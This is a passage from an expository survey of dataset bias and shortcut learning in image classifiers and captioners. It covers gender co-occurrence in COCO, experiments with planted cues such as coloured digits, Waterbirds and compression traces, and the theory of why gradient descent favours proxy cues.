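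*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three much larger collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of the web). Liu and He trained a modern network on a million pictures from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three pretend datasets at random from YFCC alone. A network trained to tell these apart did no better than chance on new pictures.

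The network evidently used cues that people miss. Liu and He suspected that it was detecting traces of file compression or colour processing, so they added noise, blur or colour changes to every picture. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, and they concluded that such traces were not the main explanation.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a remaining clue to a picture's source in the faint marks left by resizing it to the network's standard input. The marks depend on the picture's original size, and original sizes differ among the three collections. They gave meaningless computer-generated textures to three classifiers trained on the real photographs. When the textures measured 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. An extra resizing step, meant to weaken the marks, cut accuracy on real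 photographs from about 85% to about 70%.

They also argue that the collections hardly differ in content. An algorithm that sorted the pictures into three groups by content, without the dataset labels, matched the true datasets only 47% of the time. But this test is too strict, because such an algorithm groups pictures by whatever varies most, perhaps indoor versus outdoor scenes, and can miss a smaller but consistent difference. A simple classifier given the same content measurements and the dataset labels reached 67%, though the measurements may have retained some trace of picture size.

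To avoid the problem, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, used a captioning model to describe each picture in one sentence and trained a classifier on the sentences alone. It identified the right dataset 63.8% of the time. Resizing marks are very unlikely to carry over into a sentence, so the datasets do differ in content. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has many digital graphics.

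Both kinds of difference are real, and the dispute is about how much each contributes. It also shows a risk of auditing with classifiers, because a classifier trained to detect differences in content may rely on picture size instead, which is a form of shortcut learning.

Liu and He point out that their test measures how well a dataset covers the world, which is separate from stereotyping. A dataset of indoor furniture would cover the world very badly but contain almost no social bias. To find a link between laptops and men, researchers have to count how often the two appear together within a single dataset.

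### Counting who appears with what

Zhao and colleagues made such counts for COCO and for imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and with who or what plays each role in it. The person doing the activity is the "agent". They kept 212 activities that people commonly do, and 66 COCO objects that often appear with people. For an activity or object $o$ and a gender $g$, their bias score $b(o,g)$ is that gender's share of the people who appear with $o$. For men it is

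$$b(o,\text{man}) = \frac{n(o,\text{man})}{n(o,\text{man}) + n(o,\text{woman})},$$

where $n$ counts how often the two labels occur together. In imSitu's training pictures men fill 33% of the agent roles in cooking, so cooking scores 0.33 for "man" and 0.67 for "woman".

By this measure, 64.6% of imSitu's activities lean towards men, with an average score of 0.71. In COCO, 86.6% of objects lean towards men, with an average score of 0.65.

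The COCO figure is easy to misread because Zhao and colleagues count an object as leaning male if it scores above one half, while COCO has roughly three men to every woman. At that ratio, an object with no connection to gender would score about 0.75. An object that scores 0.65 leans male by their definition, yet a picture containing it is more likely than average to show a woman. Only 37.9% of the objects score 0.7 or higher. Surfboards do exceed the overall ratio. According to Tang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, 90% of COCO's surfboard pictures show only men, which is odds of nine to one, three times the overall odds.

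The captions also contain correlations between words. In the master's thesis *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) found that the phrase "a man in a" occurs 2,658 times in COCO's training captions and is followed by "suit" in 433 of those cases. A captioner trained on COCO described somebody as "a man in a suit and tie looking at a laptop" when the picture showed neither a suit nor a tie. The word "man" probably led the captioner to add the clothing.

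#### From the data to the predictions

Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on each dataset and calculated the same scores from its predictions for new pictures. In cooking, men's share fell from 33% in the training data to 16% in the predictions. The paper's abstract describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women in training and gives 68% for the predictions, but these figures are the percentage-point differences between women's and men's shares. Women outnumbered men by two to one in the training pictures and by about five to one in the predictions.

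To summarise the change over all activities or objects, they average it in the direction of the existing lean:

$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{g} \; \sum_{o \,:\, b^*(o,g) > 1/2} \bigl( \tilde b(o,g) - b^*(o,g) \bigr),$$

where $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde b$ is the score in the predictions and $|O|$ is the number of activities or objects. The result was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for COCO. Stronger leans grew more.

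Predictions for keyboards and mice in COCO, the objects here most similar to a laptop, each shifted towards men by more than 0.1. This may mean that the model used the objects to infer gender, but a general preference for "man" would produce the same shift. Cooking is better evidence, because its predictions shifted towards women in a dataset where most activities lean male. The model scores each pairing of an activity with an agent separately, so it could learn to associate cooking directly with women.

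#### Forcing the ratios back

The correction that Zhao and colleagues propose leaves the trained model alone and changes how its scores become labels. For each activity, the share of men among the predicted agents has to stay close to the share in the training data:

$$b^* - \gamma \;\le\; \frac{\text{predicted men}}{\text{predicted men} + \text{predicted women}} \;\le\; b^* + \gamma.$$

The margin $\gamma$ is set at 0.05, so between 28% and 38% of cooks should be labeled as men. The algorithm first labels all the test pictures as usual. If it labels too few cooks as men, it raises the score for "man" slightly in every cooking picture and labels them all again, for up to 100 rounds. The first labels to change are those where the scores for "man" and "woman" were closest.

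This cut the average amplification on the test pictures by 40.5% for imSitu and 47.5% for COCO, and accuracy barely changed. The algorithm can't always satisfy every constraint. For example, men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, well below the permitted range.

The method assumes that the test pictures have the same gender ratios as the training pictures. Suppose 50 of 100 new cooking pictures show men and the model labels every picture correctly. The constraint allows at most 38 men, so the correction would make at least 12 correct labels wrong. Hendricks and colleagues object to this assumption and to the need for the whole test set at once, since a captioner normally has to handle each picture as it arrives. The correction also doesn't change the evidence the model uses, so a model that inferred gender from a frying pan would still do so, but with a different threshold.

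### Predicting gender with the person covered

Counts can include only what somebody has labelled, but a captioner receives pixels and may use links that nobody thought to count. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, searched for these more broadly. They trained a standard image classifier to separate COCO pictures labelled female from those labelled male. They then removed part of the information from every picture, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this for many kinds of removal. (They oppose using such classifiers in practice, and used them only to measure what the data contain.)

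Each result is an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier gives a random picture labelled female a higher score for "female" than a random picture labelled male. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Accuracy would be misleading here because 69.2% of the pictures are labelled male, so a program that always answered "male" would be right that often, even though its AUC would be 50%.

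| What the classifier received | AUC, % |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| The person alone, on black | 92.7 |
| The surroundings, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6 |
| A list of the labelled objects in the picture | 75.4 |
| The person's outline alone, as a white shape on black | 74.8 |
| The surroundings, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
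| A white rectangle where the person was, on black | 58.0 |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0 |

Even three colour values carry some information about whether a picture shows a woman or a man. Meister and colleagues attribute this to the many men pictured on grassy sports fields and the many women photographed close up. Women take up 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for men.

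The black rectangle comes closest to the laptop question because it hides the person entirely. The classifier still ranked the two pictures correctly in about seven pairs out of ten. Some of that accuracy comes from the rectangle's size and position rather than the scenery, as the 58.0% for the white rectangle shows. When only the person's exact shape is blacked out, the figure is much higher, at 79.6%. Hendricks and colleagues covered people in nearly this way to train Equalizer, assuming that the covered picture should give no reason to prefer "man" or "woman", but such pictures still contain plenty of clues.

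These links also appear in OpenImages, another large public dataset. A classifier trained on COCO pictures with the rectangle had an AUC of 60.7% on OpenImages pictures altered in the same way.

An audit of this kind can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a captioner uses it. The classifiers that received only the surroundings had nothing else to use, whereas a captioner's input normally includes the person too. In the first two rows of the table, adding the surroundings to a visible person raised the AUC by only 0.7 points, which suggests that a captioner has little to gain from them when the person is visible. The gain could still be large in the few pictures where the person is tiny or turned away, and a model might rely on the surroundings even where it gains nothing. Meister and colleagues also warn that a model trained for another task may never learn the links they found.

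### How accurate the labels are

All these gender counts for COCO depend on its captions, whose writers sometimes guessed. Hendricks and colleagues mention a snowboarder, and Bhargava gives other examples. In a blurred picture of somebody doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, nothing reveals the rider's gender, yet three of the five writers put "man" and the other two put "person". For a distant figure on a bench under a red umbrella, three put "woman". The writers themselves seem to have inferred gender from the motorcycle and the umbrella.

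Writers also made plain mistakes. Bhargava found 77 pictures of a single person in which four writers used a female word and the fifth a male one. The reverse occurred 47 times, although more pictures were described as male by all five writers (5,058) than as female (3,012). If the four were right each time, a lone writer mistook a woman for a man in about 2.5% of these pictures of women, and a man for a woman in about 0.9% of those of men. Like the captioner, people mistook women for men more often than the reverse, but they made such errors much less often than it did.

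The usual labelling rule discards many of these open conflicts, but it keeps the motorcyclist, because nobody wrote "woman".

Tang and colleagues checked how often labels of this kind are correct. They applied a similar rule, with a longer list of gender words, to pictures of one person, then sampled 200 labelled "women" and 200 labelled "men". A majority of three evaluators confirmed 92% of the "women" labels and 95% of the "men" labels, a difference that could be chance with samples of this size. In most of the unconfirmed cases, the evidence was too vague or hidden for the evaluators to tell, and the caption writers had apparently relied on context or stereotype. Caption writers may have guessed more often than these figures suggest, since the evaluators saw the same surroundings and could have made the same guesses.

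Another comparison found lower agreement. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), crowd workers labelled the gender expression of people in COCO who were large enough in the picture to judge. Meister and colleagues report that caption-based labels match the workers' labels 85.4% of the time when a gender word is required in two captions instead of one. The two checks used different pictures and rules, but together they suggest that roughly 5% to 15% of the labels are doubtful.

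The captioning error is therefore an imperfect example of a proxy learned from accurate data, because women are scarce in the training pictures and some of the labels are guesses from context. But bad labels can't explain most of the errors. The 2018 baseline captioned 34.1% of the women as men. If 8% of the "women" labels were doubtful and the baseline's captions had differed from all of them, they would account for 8 of those 34 points, or about 15 at the lower rate of agreement. The baseline also did badly on pictures where most of the caption writers had mentioned gender, and few of those labels can have been guesses.

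The effect of guessed labels during training is harder to estimate. Training on them rewards a captioning model for inferring gender from the surroundings when the person is unclear, and the model may then do the same when the person is clear. An audit of COCO cannot separate this effect from the ordinary statistical link between objects and gender, because both are in the same captions. Separating them requires training data in which the experimenter knows every label and controls the contextual cue.

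## Experiments with planted cues

Researchers can test whether a link in the training data causes errors by creating the link themselves. They add a cue to the training pictures, or control one already there, and choose how often it matches the label. They then test the trained model on pictures where the cue no longer matches. If its accuracy collapses, and that of a model trained without the link doesn't collapse in the same way, the link caused the collapse. An audit can't establish this because it shows only that a cue is available. The intended feature remains visible in these experiments, as it did in the small test with stars and moons, so the network can use either that feature or the cue.

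### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, started with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The task was to sort the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognised every digit would score only 75%. Then they coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the resulting label in 80% of the pictures in one part of the training data, 90% in the other, and only 10% of the test pictures.

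| Rule | Accuracy in training, % | Accuracy in the test, % |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the digit alone (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Go by the colour alone (calculated) | about 85 | 10 |
| Network trained on coloured digits | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network trained on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The network trained on coloured digits did far worse than guessing, which would give 50%. It evidently relied on colour for most of its answers. (Its training score is slightly above what colour can deliver, probably because it had also memorised some of the pictures.)

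By the standard of its training data, the network was right to do this. When the colour and the digit point to different classes, the odds that the colour is right are

$$\frac{0.85}{0.15} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 1.9,$$

or almost two to one. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training will adopt an irrelevant cue that predicts the label better than the intended feature does. It doesn't show that a network will choose such a cue over an equally good intended feature.

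The flipped labels make the design more realistic than it looks. Because the colour depends on the label after flipping, it predicts the wrong labels as well as the right ones. COCO may contain something similar. When caption writers guess "man" because they see a motorcycle, the motorcycle predicts their guess better than anything visible about the rider does.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test without flipped labels. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each class its own colour tint. The objects remained as recognisable as before, and a network trained on the untinted photographs scored 94.8%. The network trained on tinted ones scored 16.5% in the test, where guessing would give 10%. It could have learned to recognise the objects but hardly did, presumably because a tint is easier to learn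 than the look of a frog or a truck.

### Birds on the wrong background

Colour tints are crude, and few real datasets have anything like them. Backgrounds are a more natural cue. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

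Average accuracy can hide failures on rare combinations, so Sagawa and colleagues divided the pictures into four groups by bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

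That 60% depends heavily on how long the network trains. The network had reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, including the few exceptions, some of which it may have memorised. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, though average accuracy was still 93.8%. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. A remedy can therefore look much better or worse depending on which version of ordinary training it is compared with.

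Gowda and colleagues give their baseline's accuracy for all four groups, in per cent:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 95.3 | 40.8 |
| Waterbirds | 12.5 | 77.0 |

The lowest figure has two possible causes, the same two as the laptop caption. A network might call a gull in a forest a landbird because of the forest, or because most birds in the training set are landbirds. If 56 pictures are 5% of the waterbirds, the set has about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds, roughly the ratio of women to men in COCO. But a general preference for "landbird" would raise accuracy for landbirds on either background, and their accuracy fell by more than 54 points when they were on water. The background must have outweighed both the bird's appearance and that preference.

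### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% themselves, whereas Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied how much networks rely on the backgrounds in ordinary photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. Then they cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures.

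Cutting and pasting damages a picture, and the damage itself could lower accuracy. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two altered sets. In one, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class, so a fish might move to a different stretch of water. In the other, the background comes from a random class. Both sets contain the same damage, so the difference in accuracy measures reliance on the background. The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the first group relied less on backgrounds. They tested two likely reasons, the larger number of pictures and the finer classes, and found no support for either.

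For 87.5% of the objects in the same paper, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is a worst case, because the researchers could search many backgrounds for one that worked. Even the most effective insect backgrounds made the network label only about half of the objects from other classes "insect".

After changing only the test pictures, Xiao and colleagues changed the training pictures too, training a network on objects with random backgrounds. Given only a background, this network scored 15%, barely above the 11% expected from guessing, whereas networks trained on backgrounds alone reach 40% to 50%. On test pictures with random backgrounds, it beat the normally trained network by 17.3 points. Much of the reliance on backgrounds therefore came from the link between object and background in the training pictures. But the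 new network did worse on unaltered photographs, where the background helps identify the object.

The most accurate networks in the study were better than the others at guessing the class from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background changed. A network that is better at using a cue evidently doesn't have to depend on it more.

### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, also made cues conflict at test time. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks chose among 16 categories. The score, called shape bias, is

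$$\frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}},$$

and it leaves out every answer that matches neither.

People classified the pictures by shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and three other convolutional networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. To test whether the training pictures caused this difference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. The same network design can rely on either shape or texture, depending on which one predicts the label in training.

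One reason ordinary ImageNet training would favour texture is that small patches are nearly enough to classify the pictures. A modified network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain an outline, had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Its score fell to 10% on the repainted pictures.

#### Newer models

Models trained on both pictures and text have shown a higher shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the same images to vision-language models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models picked from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and serves as the image network in many of the other models, scored about 60%.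 Prompts that asked for shape or texture changed the score, but only within a range of 49% to 72%.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 2026 on seven other conflicts. The one most like texture against shape combines the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, while four models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families did so 42.1% to 60.4% of the time. When a written word contradicted the object it covered, models within the Qwen3.5 family alone ranged from following the object in 29.4% of answers to following it in 96.5%. Preferences differ so much, even between sizes of one model, that results for one are little help in predicting another's.

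#### Doubts about the test

Some of the original gap between people and networks may come from the images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the repainting fills the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. The textures also contain pieces of shape, such as the contours of whole chairs. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

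Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its usual accuracy when they smoothed the pictures to reduce texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the shuffling. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. This is good evidence that the networks use more than texture, but the smoothing was mild and, by the paper's own measure, left about half of the texture. A newer convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65% after the shuffling, so the dependence on local shape is not a fixed trait of these networks either.

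Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape bias score because a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. This matters in practice because many of the images are hard to recognise. With every ImageNet label available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of them and the texture in 21%, and gave some other answer about three quarters of the time. Kim and colleagues made cleaner images that contain either a shape or a texture. On these, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, which is effectively no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The new images test how well a network can use each cue, but they don't force it to choose between them. A network that can use both equally well might still follow texture when the two conflict.

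Most of these objections don't apply to the experiment with the repainted training set, because the two networks it compared were tested on the same flawed images and differed only in their training.

### Invisible cues: compression and cameras

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the faint traces that cameras and file formats leave in the pixels. People can't see these traces, so they are less likely to suspect them than a background or a texture. The traces can become proxies because photographers tend to use different equipment for different subjects. Photographs of football, for example, usually have a longer focal length than photographs of plots of land. Resizing leaves similar traces, which Saleknia and Sabokrou used to tell datasets apart.

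The researchers first measured how strongly an image's class was already associated with its JPEG compression settings. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0, for no association, to 1, when one variable determines the other. It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two datasets also differ in size and in their classes.

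#### Planting the link in ImageNet

Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 compression settings by combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour. They randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then applied it to a chosen percentage of the pictures in that class and gave each remaining picture a random setting. At 0%, the setting is unrelated to the class. At 100%, every picture in a class has the same setting, but the setting alone still can't identify the class because about 45 classes share it.

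They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and measured three things:

- How well a simple classifier could recover the compression setting from the network's internal features.
- How well those features identified the object in ordinary pictures. The test gives each picture the class of the training pictures with the most similar features.
- How far compression distracted the network. They compressed a test picture like the other pictures of its own class, and then like pictures of different classes, and took the difference in accuracy.

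As the link grew stronger, the features contained more information about compression, and compression interfered more with the network's predictions. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures did not fall noticeably while the link was weak, but dropped as the link became strong. On test pictures compressed by the same scheme as the training set, accuracy rose instead, so the networks that depended most on compression would have scored best on an in-distribution test.

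The features also contained more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, although only compression had been tied to the classes. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the early layers picked up information about compression and the deeper layers gradually lost it, but when training included a strong planted link between compression and class, the deeper layers kept it. Two vision transformers, a different type of network, gave the same overall result, and so did an experiment that tied image size to the class instead of compression.

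When the planted link was set to zero, compression was harder to detect from the network's features than after training on unaltered ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak natural link in ImageNet matters too. But compressing every picture at random also trains a network to ignore compression, whether or not a link existed before, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the natural link.

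#### Captions and camera settings

Many current models learn from captions instead of class labels. To study these models, Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million pictures whose files still recorded the camera settings, taken from LAION, an enormous collection of captioned web images. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. The link between topic and camera settings had its natural strength in one subset (a Cramér's V of 0.255), was stronger in another (0.396) and was weaker in the third (0.166).

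They then trained networks on each subset with CLIP's method of matching pictures to captions. The stronger link consistently made the networks more sensitive to a change of camera, and the weaker link tended to make them less sensitive. The networks trained on the subset with the weaker link also recognised objects best. The amount of information about the camera in the features followed no clear pattern.

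This design isolates the effect of the link less well than the compression experiment does. The researchers could not retake the pictures with another camera, so they changed the link by choosing which pictures to keep. For the stronger link, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, which also changed the mix of subjects. They report that the common topics were much the same in all three subsets, but a narrower range of pictures could still explain part of the loss in object recognition.

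#### What augmentation changed

Augmentation means altering training pictures at random, for instance by rotating them, so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. Stojnić and colleagues tried it on ordinary ImageNet, with no planted link. Blurring made the network less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. Blurring combined with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both kinds of sensitivity. They also tried to correct the network after training by adding a layer that makes compression settings hard to recover from the features. The table gives the results in per cent, with distraction in percentage points. A random guess at the compression setting would be right 16.7% of the time.

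| | Compression setting recovered | Distraction by compression | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Extra augmentation | 30.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Extra layer afterwards | 31.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

Augmentation roughly halved the distraction and lowered accuracy by about one point. But it raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on paintings and other artistic versions from 34.5% to 37.7%. Stojnić and colleagues attribute these gains to the reduced sensitivity to pixel traces. A simpler explanation is possible, since training on grey pictures should itself help a network recognise pencil drawings.

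### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

Planted links are usually much stronger than natural ones. In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the bird 95% of the time, while the link between compression and class in ordinary ImageNet is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weak planted links of this kind did not noticeably reduce accuracy. So if men are only slightly more common with laptops than without them, we can't use a collapse in accuracy at 95% agreement to estimate how many caption errors laptops cause.

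Natural cues also overlap. An experimenter can recolour a digit without changing its shape, but a laptop tends to appear with a desk, a chair, a seated posture and a screen that hides part of the body. Removing the laptop still leaves the desk as a cue, and changing the posture also alters how the person looks. The match between a natural cue and the label can vary with the setting too. The share of men among laptop users might be quite different in pictures of offices and pictures of cafés, and a network could learn both rates.

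It isn't clear how changing a network's reliance on one cue affects its reliance on others. In the compression experiments, strengthening one link made the network more sensitive to other traces, and reducing its sensitivity to compression reduced its sensitivity to the others. Stojnić and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work, in which suppressing one bias made networks rely more on others. The two findings may be compatible because compression, resizing and camera traces are all fine pixel detail. Blurring removes some of each, but no similar operation would remove both a laptop and a desk.

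In CelebA, the link between hair colour and gender occurs naturally. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair, its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. That worst-group accuracy is lower than on Waterbirds, so natural links can evidently accompany failures just as large as planted ones. The cause is harder to identify, however, because blond men may also differ from blond women in hair length or in how consistently people label their hair as blond.

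Selecting photographs instead of altering them is a compromise between the two approaches. Gowda and colleagues selected pictures from CelebA so that hair colour would predict gender, and trained a network mainly on blonde women and non-blonde men. The network then classified most non-blonde women as men, even though CelebA's portraits show the face clearly. It labelled only 27.7% of non-blonde women correctly, compared with 92.2% of blonde women. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the captioning error. But hair colour is part of a person's appearance, unlike a laptop, and it predicted gender almost perfectly in the selected pictures.

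## Theory of why training favours the easier cue

Suppose a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or learn to find the arrow, and either rule would give the right answer on every page. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues use this thought experiment in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). As with the stars and moons, both rules fit the training data, so more pages with arrows would not rule either one out. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the way it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the network's architecture, the loss function, the optimisation procedure and the selection of training examples. According to a summary in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues found in many areas of machine learning that models with equal training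 scores behave differently once people use them.

Sometimes the rule that uses the accompanying cue fits the data better, as in the odds example for "man" and "woman", and the resulting errors are then not a failure of optimisation. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a trade-off, for a class of regression models, between reliance on a spurious cue and in-distribution test error, so some reliance can lower that error.

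This explanation is incomplete, because networks also use a proxy when the intended cue alone determines the label. A bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, so a network that used only the body could be right every time. Most of the theory is about why training doesn't find that rule.

### Two cues and one training step

A small example with invented numbers shows how the preference arises. A program has to predict a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Each picture gives it two numbers:

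- The intended cue has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label.
- The proxy has size 5 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of pictures. The other 10% are the exceptions.

Size stands for how strongly a cue registers in the input, as a large background might compared with a small bird. The program multiplies the intended cue by a weight $w$ and the proxy by a weight $v$, adds the results to get a score $f$, and predicts the sign of $f$. The product $yf$ is called the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the program's confidence. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, is

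$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-yf}\bigr).$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how fast the change would reduce the average loss. Both weights start at zero, where every picture has the same influence, a factor of ½. The pushes on the two weights are

$$\text{intended: } \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{proxy: } \tfrac12 \times 5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 2.0.$$

These are the weights after one step of size 1. An ordinary picture has a margin of $0.5 + 2.0 \times 5 = 10.5$. An exception has a margin of $0.5 - 10 = -9.5$, so the program misclassifies every exception with high confidence, although the intended cue alone would have given the correct answer.

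The proxy gets the bigger push whenever its size, multiplied by the difference between how often it agrees with the label and how often it disagrees, exceeds the size of the intended cue. Here the product is $5 \times 0.8 = 4$, and the intended cue's size is 1. A proxy this size would get the bigger push even if it agreed with the label in only 61% of pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same condition for an idealised network with a separate part for each cue. Under that condition, the expected loss at the start of training rises on the exceptions and falls on ordinary pictures.

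Further training corrects the mistake in this example. Each picture's influence is $1/(1+e^{yf})$, which after the first step is nearly 1 for an exception and about 0.00003 for an ordinary picture. The exceptions therefore cause almost all of the subsequent change in the weights, which lowers the proxy's weight and raises the intended cue's. In the long run the proxy adds or subtracts only about 1.1, while the intended cue's contribution keeps growing and outweighs it.

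But the growth is logarithmic. The proxy still contributes a tenth as much as the intended cue after about 100,000 steps, and a twentieth as much after nearly six billion.

The end point of this process is the maximum-margin rule. Its weights are the smallest ones, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training picture a margin of at least 1. In the example they must satisfy

$$w + 5v \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w - 5v \ge 1.$$

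Adding the two conditions gives $w \ge 1$, so the smallest solution is $w = 1$, $v = 0$. The proxy drops out completely.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyse the same kind of example in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They treat it as a puzzle that the maximum-margin rule does not use the background, even though the four combinations of label and proxy seem to capture everything important about cows and camels on grass and sand. They find two ways in which real training could still go wrong.

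One is the slow correction just described, which they call a statistical skew. They prove that, for a family of easy tasks, the proxy's share of the score shrinks only as fast as one over the logarithm of training time, and more slowly the more often the proxy agrees with the label. Because training time is limited, a network can still have much of its early reliance on the proxy when training stops.

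To test this on neural networks, they built a training set in which a planted cue matched the label in exactly half the pictures. They then repeated the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating a picture adds no new example and leaves the maximum-margin rule unchanged, but networks trained on the repeated version relied more on the cue. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

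### When a model can memorise the exceptions

The other failure persists even with unlimited training. In the example, the program had to give up the proxy because it had no other way to classify the exceptions. But real pictures contain thousands of accidental details, which a model can use to memorise individual exceptions instead.

Suppose each exception also contains a detail of size 10 that appears in no other picture, such as a particular arrangement of leaves. The program gets an additional weight for each detail. If the training set has 20 exceptions, the maximum-margin weights are about 0.46 for the intended cue, 0.11 for the proxy and 0.11 for each detail. Their squares add up to 0.46, compared with 1 for the rule that uses only the intended cue. Every training picture has a margin of 1. A new exception, whose details the program has never seen, has a margin of about $0.46 - 0.54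 = -0.08$, so the program misclassifies it. With more than 24 exceptions, memorising them adds too much to the sum of squares, and the intended cue outweighs the proxy again.

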